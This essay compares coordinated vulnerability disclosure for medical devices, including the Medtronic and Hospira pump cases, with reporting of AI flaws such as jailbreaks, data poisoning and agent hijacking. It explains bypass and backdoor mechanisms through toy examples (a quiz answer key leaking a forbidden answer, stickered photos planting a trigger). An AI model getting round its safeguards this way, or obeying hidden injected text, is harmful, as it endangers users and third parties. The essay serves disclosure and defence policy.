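# Disclosing AI Model Vulnerabilities: Lessons from Medical Device Security

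## What coordinated disclosure is, and what is being disclosed

Coordinated disclosure is the computer security field's usual way of handling a dangerous flaw that an outsider finds in a product people depend on. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the details become public after a fix is released or an agreed time has passed. This is a compromise between telling everyone at once, which lets attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a fix, and telling only the company that makes the product, which leaves its customers exposed without knowing it and allows the company to do nothing.

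Since 2008, researchers have reported flaws in pacemakers, insulin pumps and hospital equipment, and manufacturers have had to learn to receive these reports and act on them. AI developers are now in a similar position, as outsiders find ways to bypass a model's safeguards or signs that someone has tampered with its training data. Whether medical device practices suit these AI findings depends a good deal on what counts as a flaw in each field.

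A report usually goes first to the vendor, the manufacturer or AI developer responsible for the flawed product. Sometimes a neutral coordinator passes reports between finders and vendors and publishes advisories. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. People can ask CERT/CC for help when a vendor does not answer, when several vendors may share a flaw, or when the vendor and finder disagree about whether a flaw exists or how serious it is. CERT/CC now also takes reports of AI flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

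The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, is the federal government's coordinator for vulnerability disclosure, including for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. It reviews them before they go on sale, monitors them afterwards, and can direct a manufacturer to warn users about a vulnerability and repair it, according to *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

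### From finding to publishing

In coordinated disclosure, a vulnerability is usually found, reported, confirmed, scored for severity, fixed and then published. In a hypothetical case, a researcher buys a second-hand infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The researcher discovers that any computer on the same network can change the pump's settings without a password.

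The researcher writes up the vulnerability and sends the report to the manufacturer, or to a coordinator if the manufacturer has no obvious address for reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, says a good report has a summary, a minimal demonstration and an assessment of the impact. It suggests that vendors contact the researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or leak them by accident.

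Next the vendor has to confirm that the flaw is real, which in practice means reproducing it. If a coordinator is involved, its analysts check the report too. The vendor then scores the flaw, because vendors receive more reports than their engineers can handle at once and need to know which matter most. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CISA warns vendors not to assume, when judging risk, that customers have already put the recommended protections in place. The flaw in our imaginary pump would pose much less risk on a locked-down network, but the manufacturer does not know what network the pump is on.

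Fixing the flaw is mainly the vendor's job. The best outcome is a software patch. Failing that, the vendor or coordinator can recommend a compensating control, a measure outside the product that lowers risk without fixing the flaw, such as moving the pumps to a separate network. The person who reported the flaw often helps too, because they know how to trigger it and can check that the patch works. Open Charge Alliance's slides *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describe a process that ends with an advisory on CISA's website and in which a laboratory tests patches when the vendor or researcher stops responding. During this work the flaw is under embargo, an agreed period in which the parties keep it from the public.

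Publication normally takes the form of an advisory, which describes the flaw, lists the affected versions, gives a severity score and explains what users should do. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an ideal case in which the vendor and the reporter publish on the same day. CISA discourages "silent fixes", where a vendor repairs a flaw and never mentions it, because customers are far less likely to install an update if they haven't been told why they need it.

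In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, deployment comes last, after the public has learned of the vulnerability. This step falls to the deployers, who run the product and may be hospitals, clinics or sometimes patients. An attacker and a hospital may therefore read the same advisory on the same morning, and the hospital then has to update every pump it owns. The parties can allow for rollout time when they choose the publication date, as the Open Charge Alliance slides recommend, but they can't eliminate the gap between publication and deployment.

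### How the devices communicate

A pacemaker or implantable defibrillator is a small battery-powered computer under the skin, with a radio in it. Doctors read its heart data and change its settings wirelessly with a programmer, a console in the clinic. Some programmers work through a wand that the doctor holds against the patient's chest, and others communicate by radio from across the room. At home the patient may have a bedside monitor, which normally only reads data from the implant and sends it over a phone or internet connection to the manufacturer's servers, where the clinic can view it.

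An attacker could get in through any link in this chain. Someone near the patient could imitate a programmer if the implant does not check who is sending the commands. The programmer is a computer, and an attacker who alters its software controls a trusted device. The home monitor is kept in a private house, where its holder has time to take it apart, and it connects to both the implant and the manufacturer's network. The servers are a more familiar target, but a break-in there could affect many patients at once.

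A nurse sets the dose on a hospital infusion pump at the bedside. The pump also connects, often wirelessly, to a hospital server that sends it a drug library (a list of medicines with safe dose limits) and collects records of what it has delivered. An attacker could therefore reach the pump through the hospital network, the server, or a port on the pump itself.

GAO gives an example of how an attack can spread through a hospital's network. The attacker gets in with a fraudulent email and takes over a server connected to a patient's heart monitor. While scanning the network, the attacker finds the other heart monitors and can switch them all off. The attacker can then move on to other devices.

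That scenario is hypothetical, and there is less evidence of actual attacks. GAO cites an FBI notice reporting that 53 percent of connected medical and other internet-linked devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities as of January 2022. But the US health department said in 2023 that the available data did not show device vulnerabilities among the most common ways attackers get into hospitals. Ransomware, which encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment, did affect devices from at least two manufacturers in 2017. Still, most disclosure in this field concerns harm that could happen, as do most arguments over how urgent a report is.

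### Jailbreaks and data poisoning

AI developers commonly train a model to refuse certain requests, and they may also add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

For example, librarians might set up a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. It refuses when one reader asks for the murderer's name. A second reader asks for a school quiz on the final chapter, with an answer key, and the key names the murderer. The second reader found a wording that the safeguard did not cover. Nobody stole a password, and the software ran exactly as its programmers wrote it.

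If the same trick worked on every forbidden topic, not only the endings of novels, it would resemble a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. These include requests for help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that every system it tested was open to some form of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

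Data poisoning happens before the model exists. Someone plants material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose a company trains a program to tell cats from dogs, using captioned photographs from the web. A prankster posts several hundred pictures of dogs, each with a small yellow sticker in the corner and the caption "cat". The program learns that a yellow sticker means a cat. It goes wrong only when a sticker appears, so the company's tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal the problem.

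Hidden behavior like this, which a particular trigger activates, is called a backdoor. (The word also covers hidden access to a device, such as through an address built into its software.) Poisoning can also make a model worse overall, without any trigger. In either case, the flaw is both in the data, which may sit on a website the developer does not control, and in every model trained on it. A person who finds the stickered photographs may not know which models those are.

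### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

People in security, safety engineering and AI research use these four words differently, so a report can go to the wrong team. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a reporting tool for AI systems, defines all four.

"Flaw" is their broadest term. It means a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" are both defined as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but safety engineers use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" when they discuss threats to software.

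This distinction is useful in the reporting form, where the reporter answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A third question identifies child sexual abuse material, which is often illegal even to possess, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. On this scheme, the imaginary pump with no password has a vulnerability. A pump that miscalculates a dose without any attacker involved is a hazard, and an overdose is an incident. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused is a vulnerability, while a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to an honest user is a hazard until someone follows the advice and is harmed. Poisoned data is harder to classify. The backdoor is a vulnerability, but planting it could also count as an incident if it broke a policy.

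Other definitions differ. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design, which works only if the developer has written down what the model is for. The paper also quotes the definition of a vulnerability behind the CVE list, which requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The library chatbot's quiz does not obviously damage any of these, since the novel was never secret and the service stayed up, though one could argue that the chatbot's integrity suffered.

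### Where AI flaws may differ from device flaws

Common software vulnerabilities come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a badly configured access control. With the pump's missing password, an engineer can point to where the check should be, but learned behavior has no such place. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI models fail in ways people do not predict, and that the cause of a particular failure is often hard to determine afterwards. The repairs also differ, and Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. They add that everyone expects a learned system to make some mistakes, so a repeatable method of getting spam past a filter is worth reporting, but a single missed message barely is.

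Despite this difference, Sinha and colleagues argue against building separate disclosure institutions for AI, because most AI systems are models wrapped in layers of ordinary software and attackers target whichever part is weakest. A case involving ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users, supports their argument. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws that, in certain conditions, allowed an attacker to control a session remotely and impersonate the user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers chained conventional software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A vendor that sent software reports to one team and model reports to another might well miss an attack that combines both.

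OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. No pacemaker manufacturer could do that, because it depends on others to install the fix. Hospitals have to apply patches to their pumps, and a patient may have to visit a clinic to have an implant updated. Some hospital equipment is decades old and counts as a legacy device, meaning that it is still in use but updates can no longer adequately protect it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is in the position CERT/CC describes for cloud services, where the vendor is also the deployer and can repair the fault in place. However, Cattell and colleagues point out that users of such services cannot see version numbers, and that nobody can reproduce the problem once the vendor has changed the model.

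Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are at the other extreme. The developer cannot recall them and, according to Sinha and colleagues, cannot mitigate their vulnerabilities after release. In this respect they are a little like legacy devices, but some of their users don't want the vulnerabilities fixed. A hospital with an unfixable pump wants its patients to be safe, so it will read the advisory and disconnect the pump, whereas a person who downloads a model to jailbreak it wants the safeguard gone and will ignore any update. A business running an open-weight model that has been poisoned with a backdoor would gladly replace it, but someone has to tell the business about the backdoor first.

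The remaining difference, perhaps the most important for disclosure, is that AI flaws may be harder to fix, though people disagree about this. Adding a password to the pump closes that hole, but if the librarians block requests for quizzes, a reader can still ask for a crossword. Removing the stickered dogs from the web doesn't change a program that has already learned from them, and a company that trains away the yellow sticker can't be sure there isn't a blue one. Sinha and colleagues write that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. Their example is the doctored image that fools an image classifier, a problem on which researchers have made little progress in over a decade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, arguing that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They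 reject Google's view that such repairs need long-term effort.

Both sides could be right, since a developer may reliably stop each jailbreak and still face an endless supply of new ones. Conventional security has a few similar problems. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that engineers regard as unpatchable in general and handle by blocking known attacks and making new ones harder to carry out. They suggest treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, with each specific attack as a separate vulnerability inside it. That would make the records clearer, but it wouldn't settle when to publish. Coordinated disclosure depends on the fix to make publication reasonably safe, and if the fix blocks only one route, the published details show attackers where to start looking for the next.

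## How reports reach manufacturers and AI developers

Coordinated disclosure can't begin until a report reaches someone who can act on it. In two early medical device cases, this step went badly even with government officials relaying the reports.

### Jay Radcliffe's insulin pump

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, wore a wireless insulin pump and a wireless blood sugar sensor. A 2009 presentation on hardware hacking led him to try attacking them, according to the abstract of his talk *Hacking Medical Devices for Fun and Insulin* (2011). He gave the talk on August 4 that year at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and showed how wireless commands could disable his pump.

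*Black Hat Hacker Says Insulin Pump Maker Medtronic Belittles Security Flaw* (Rashid, 2011) reported that the pump accepted commands from any source and could not distinguish a trusted remote control from an attacker's. Anyone who knew a pump's serial number could make it deliver too much or too little insulin, either of which can kill. Radcliffe withheld the manufacturer's name and his exact method.

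The manufacturer was Medtronic, one of the world's biggest device makers, and one of its engineers was in the audience. By Radcliffe's account, the engineer received the slides and detailed information about the research, then did not answer when Radcliffe followed up three days later. On August 9, Medtronic assured customers that there was no real security problem. According to VentureBeat, the Department of Homeland Security contacted the company on August 12 and also got no response. Two members of Congress then asked the GAO to look into the safety of wireless medical devices. On August 25, three weeks after the talk, Radcliffe named Medtronic and the four affected models to put public pressure on the company. He told the Associated Press that Medtronic's public relations department had finally emailed him after a reporter asked about the matter (Robertson, 2011, *Insulin pump maker identified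 after hacking talk*).

Most of this account comes from Radcliffe, because Medtronic declined to discuss its dealings with him. The company said it was analyzing his public statements and was open to talking. It also said it knew of no wireless tampering outside the laboratory in more than 30 years, according to MassDevice's *Medtronic on insulin pump hacker* (2011). Radcliffe himself thought the immediate risk was low and told patients to keep using their pumps. The more worrying disagreement was over how patients could protect themselves. Medtronic had said they could turn off the pump's wireless function, but Radcliffe replied that the function he had exploited could not be turned off. If he was right, patients who followed the company's advice were no safer, and Medtronic might have avoided the mistake by answering an email.

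MITRE's entry in the CVE list, *CVE-2011-3386* (2011), describes the flaw and then quotes Medtronic's objection that tampering would be extremely difficult and that patients would hear unexpected tones from the pump and could step in.

Radcliffe did not quite follow coordinated disclosure either. He told Robertson that he had tried to work with Medtronic first, but the earliest contact in the dated accounts took place at the conference. Medtronic therefore seems to have learned the details at about the time the public learned that an unidentified insulin pump was vulnerable. In fairness to him, medical device makers offered no clear way to report a weakness. Marc Maiffret, a security executive, told Rashid that Medtronic was treating the research as "a marketing problem and not a security problem", and thought this was normal for a company with no experience of such reports.

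### Billy Rios and the Hospira pumps

Billy Rios, another independent researcher, used official channels from the start. In May 2014 he told the Department of Homeland Security and the FDA about flaws in the LifeCare PCA3, a hospital pump made by Hospira that lets patients give themselves measured doses of painkiller. The department's industrial control systems team, ICS-CERT, which later became part of CISA, acted as coordinator.

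Rios also recommended that Hospira check whether its other pumps had the same flaws. By his account, he heard through ICS-CERT five months later that Hospira was not interested. A second researcher, Jeremy Richards, had independently studied the same model. In April 2015, before a fix was available, he published his finding that anyone on the pump's network could take control of the pump without a password.

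Soon afterwards, on May 5, ICS-CERT published an advisory, almost a year after Rios's report. The FDA issued a safety notice on May 13. Richards probably hastened these warnings, but Hospira was already working on new software for the pump, so the timing alone doesn't show that he broke the deadlock.

Meanwhile, Rios had bought other Hospira pumps and checked them himself. In June 2015 he wrote that several of them shared the PCA3's software and its weaknesses. On July 31 the FDA announced that Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed a flaw in another of the company's pumps, the Symbiq. An intruder could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. The FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch from the Symbiq to other pumps, the first time it had given such advice because of a cybersecurity flaw. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any real attack.

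That advice was easier to give because Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for unrelated reasons and hospitals could buy alternatives. The FDA suggested that hospitals disconnect the pumps from the network until they switched. With this compensating control, staff would have to update each pump's drug library by hand.

Radcliffe struggled to get any answer from the manufacturer. Rios had a coordinator who could get an answer from Hospira but could not make the company look at its other products. A reporting address would have helped Radcliffe a good deal but done little for Rios, who already had a way to reach the company.

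Manufacturers and the FDA have since built much of what was missing. In December 2016 the FDA recommended that manufacturers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy, and since 2023 US law has required makers of new connected devices to submit a plan for handling reports. Large manufacturers, including Medtronic, now have product security teams and publish an address where researchers can send reports. In 2019 the FDA backed the We Heart Hackers campaign, which urged companies to bring their devices to the Biohacking Village, a hands-on laboratory at the DEF CON hacking conference. Radcliffe's later experience illustrates the difference. He had switched in 2011 to a pump from Animas, a Medtronic rival, and in 2016, while working for the security firm Rapid7, he reported flaws in an Animas pump. Animas worked with him and wrote to patients about the flaws.

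### How many AI companies accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for ways to report flaws to 264 AI companies. They drew the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories and removed duplicates. For each company, they checked bug bounty platforms (a bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports), web search results, the company's own site and its security.txt file. Website owners put this short text file in a standard location to give researchers contact details. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and a disclosure policy.

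Of the 264 companies, 96 (36 percent) had no reporting channel. Another 40 percent ran a bounty program, about 16 percent accepted reports under published rules but did not pay for them, and 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The 36 percent figure overstates the problem for the best-known models. Only 8 percent of model providers had no channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still act on them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent.

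The main difficulty in reporting jailbreaks is scope, meaning what a company agrees to consider. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three (27 percent) accepted reports of them, while six of the seven that mentioned data poisoning accepted reports of it. These numbers are small and cover only the companies that addressed the question. Still, the difference makes sense, because companies were most willing to accept flaws they could describe as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as one customer reading another's data. Data poisoning fits that description better because it corrupts the product, whereas a jailbreak makes a working product produce output its maker doesn't want.

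Seven companies justified their exclusions by saying that the supposed attack was just the model behaving as expected. Eight wanted evidence of a security impact, and five objected that the behavior could not be reproduced. OpenAI argued that model safety issues do not suit a bounty because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel, though they don't argue that companies should accept every such report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the public incidents that the researchers linked to companies in their sample, but only 5 percent of companies would accept reports about them.

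The survey's data end in August 2025, and some of the largest developers have changed their programs since then. The survey is therefore better evidence about the many smaller AI companies than about the current rules at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### One flaw, several addresses

A pump has one manufacturer, named on its label, but an AI product often runs on another company's model, and the finder may not know whose. Besides the model's name, the developer needs to know which version and mode the finder used and how they accessed it, because the safeguards may differ. For example, someone may use Claude through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside Cursor.

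Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Eight shared reports or coordinated with other organizations, nine allowed public disclosure and three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 on one run by MITRE, the nonprofit that also helps run the CVE list. Most had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter had accessed it. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, even though the answer helps the recipient decide how quickly to act.

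One study drew partly on consultations between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including developers, coordinators, academics and bounty platforms. People reporting flaws wanted short forms, while those receiving the reports wanted detailed ones. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA. Researchers who reported a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in a separate form for each. The study found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who stopped after the first form might leave the other affected developers exposed.

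FLARE-AI, the tool that came out of this work, is meant to let reporters fill in one form for all recipients. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows later questions only if earlier answers make them relevant. For example, a reporter who says that nobody could misuse the flaw doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. When the reporter tags a particular model, the tool adds that model's developer and the relevant coordinators and incident databases to a list of possible recipients. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report through their software interfaces or official email addresses. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, and the tool keeps no copy by default.

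This would save effort, but it is still unknown whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. In the early tests, researchers only refiled flaws they had already found and pointed out confusing questions. The tool also cannot make anyone read the reports it delivers, which was Rios's problem with Hospira. It suits jailbreaks better than poisoning, because it routes reports by the model they name, and someone who finds poisoned data may not have a model to name. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through shared training data.

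### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept, and on what terms

OpenAI and Anthropic treat conventional security flaws much as a software company would. OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic used to run a separate disclosure program but now directs all such reports to its bug bounty.

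Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 has many of the features that Radcliffe would have wanted. The company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to tell the reporter whether it has confirmed the flaw. It supports researchers' right to publish, provided they agree the timing with the company and wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. However, the program covers infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks. The policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks but doesn't mention payment for them.

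In March 2026 OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from this program, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat something easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them.

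The bounties that do accept jailbreaks are narrower and mostly private. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks and limited entry to invited researchers. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then moved the participants to a successor program that was also invitation-only. OpenAI's equivalent covers biological risks. Applicants to an earlier round had to find a single prompt that got answers to five forbidden questions in a new chat. OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

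| Program | Who can report | Jailbreaks accepted | Payment | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal, on biological risks | Up to $50,000 | Nothing, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty | Invited researchers | Universal, on weapons of mass destruction | Up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent |
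| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Anyone | On cyberattacks, in Claude Fable 5 | None | Findings, once the timing is agreed |

The nondisclosure agreements are broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its agreement to all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, cover even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, so they don't expire as an embargo would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that such agreements keep findings from governments and leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. If Rios had signed similar terms with Hospira, he could not have taken his findings to the FDA or told hospitals in June 2015 that other pumps had the same weaknesses.

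There is a case for some secrecy. A prompt that gets a model to give weapons advice is dangerous in itself, and so is the answer. Publishing the prompt after a fix may still help someone attack another company's model, or an open-weight model that nobody can patch. These risks justify withholding the prompt and the answer, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. Under their plan, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then.

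Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks already works more like that. Anthropic announced it in July 2026 with a draft severity scale, after the US government reportedly prompted the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement and may report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this program is open, while the one for weapons is closed, because of outside pressure rather than any difference in risk. They may be right, but the difference could also be explained by who can use the information. Security professionals can use news of a cyber jailbreak to find and repair weak software, while few people outside the laboratories and governments can do much with news of a biological one.

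### Google's reasons, and the proposal for a clearinghouse

Google rewards some reports about its AI products but excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote two of its reasons: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Google prefers that people report jailbreaks through the feedback tools inside the product.

The first reason holds for most jailbreaks, such as tricking a chatbot into swearing, because they affect only the user. It fails for the dangerous ones, which harm people outside the session. The second reason is true as far as anyone knows, but a report can still be useful. Hospitals could not repair the Symbiq, but they still needed to know it was vulnerable. Besides blocking the reported method, a developer can watch for people using it or limit who has access.

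Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback tools. The "thumbs-down" button let them label an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgment and couldn't track the complaint. A form for illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked, which an engineer would need to know. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, does have an address for reporting model problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

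The two writers are campaigning for a change, and both test models for a living or manage people who do, so their account gives the researchers' side. Anthropic's policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, so they overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to take a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. But the policy makes no clear promise about what happens to the email. Their evidence on how developers handle reports is more troubling. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, and even with those contacts he finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee to act.

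*Disclosing AI Model Vulnerabilities: Lessons from Medical Device Security* suggests that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why reports go unanswered, since a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that a developer has ignored a report for this reason.

The main proposal is an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC. It would accept jailbreak reports throughout the year, check who the reporters are and grade each finding against a common standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that developers pay into, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks people found and how long the fixes took.

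The clearinghouse would go further than CERT/CC's usual work, since CERT/CC doesn't pay researchers. Researchers would no longer have to report the same jailbreak to several developers, and companies that would prefer a low grade would no longer do the grading. But the developers would fund the clearinghouse and help write its standard, which might limit its independence, and its store of working jailbreaks would be a tempting target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in any system that centralizes reports, which is one reason their tool doesn't store them. The clearinghouse would find it harder to avoid storing reports if it had to test and grade them. Like the coordinator in the Hospira case, it would also depend on companies choosing to respond.

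### Sorting the reports

A public address for reports works for AI almost exactly as it does for medical devices. It costs little, and companies have no good excuse for not having one. A duty to acknowledge reports also carries over, but an automated reply like SpaceXAI's should not satisfy it. A useful rule would require a person to read the report within a set time and tell the finder whether the company accepts it, and if not, why. Many AI companies already do part of this. Piao and colleagues found commitments about response or repair in 65 percent of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, compared with 31 percent of those that did not.

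The volume of reports is a harder problem for AI developers than for device manufacturers. Radcliffe had to obtain radio equipment, study chip documentation and work out how his pump communicated, and Rios had to buy pumps. Few people will do that to send in a worthless report. A jailbreak takes only a chat account and some patience, and many of the results are trivial, so a developer that promised a careful answer to every report could miss the few that matter. People can also now have an AI write the report. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by an AI, and requires a working demonstration with each submission.

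Private bounties deal with this partly by limiting who can enter, but they also set entrants a test. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model and tried to pass eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned rewards, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The chats were attempts, not reports, so they don't show how many submissions an open channel would receive. But the results suggest that a fixed set of questions can separate a handful of serious findings from a huge number of failures without requiring entrants to have an established reputation.

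A developer could use the same method for reports sent to a public address. It could ask reporters to show that a jailbreak works repeatedly on a set of test questions, then have a person examine those that pass. Sorting reports by subject would also help. Transluce, an AI research group, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for reporting flaws it finds through its evaluations. Under this policy, universal jailbreaks and weaknesses involving cyberattacks or biological weapons count as security vulnerabilities, and the developer gets advance warning of them. Most other unwanted behavior falls into a separate category.

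Such a filter, which tests for breadth, would reject a jailbreak that works on only one dangerous question. Publishing its questions would also show attackers which answers the developer most wants to protect. Developers could keep the exact questions private, publish the standard for passing, and offer a separate route for narrow but dangerous findings. They would still have to pay people to read the reports, as device manufacturers do, and far more people can report a flaw in an AI model than in a medical device.

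## Legal protection for people who look for flaws

Finding a flaw often means getting past the manufacturer's protections. In the United States this can be illegal, even for a researcher who owns the device and plans to report the flaw privately.

### Copyright law and the anti-hacking law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Companies first used it to protect entertainment such as films on DVD, according to Boing Boing's *EFF to FDA* (2016). But copyright also covers software, so the ban can extend to the encryption on a heart monitor or the password on a clinic's programmer. The ban can also block uses that infringe no copyright, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). A researcher may therefore break the law by decrypting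 a pump's software to look for a missing password check.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban itself is hindering a lawful use. An exemption lets someone break the lock but not distribute tools for breaking it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also lets victims sue. People testing their own pump on their own bench don't need anyone else's authorization, but they need the owner's to test a hospital's network or an AI company's servers.

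The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are allowed to use part of a computer system do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This makes it harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as hacking, although the Court left some room for argument. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear how far the policy protects someone who tests an AI model for bias or harmful answers. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, has asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI research.

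### How device researchers won an exemption

In November 2014, Radcliffe, who had hacked his own insulin pump, and three others asked for a medical device exemption. The others were Hugo Campos, who had campaigned for access to the data from his own heart implant; Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy; and Benjamin West, an independent device researcher. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic represented them. The four wanted to let patients access their own data and let researchers study the safety, security and effectiveness of devices implanted in or attached to patients.

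The Medical Device Research Coalition's *Petition of a Coalition of Medical Device Researchers for Exemption* (2014) argues that outsiders often find flaws before manufacturers do. Manufacturers rarely consent to such research, partly because a flaw can lead to recalls and lawsuits. The petition compares copying software for study to quoting a book in a review, which US law generally permits as fair use. It adds that the copy could not compete with the original, since only the device can treat a patient. The petition also predicts that the problem will grow, because FDA guidance published a month earlier encouraged manufacturers to add security controls. These controls would make devices safer, but researchers would have to bypass them to examine the software.

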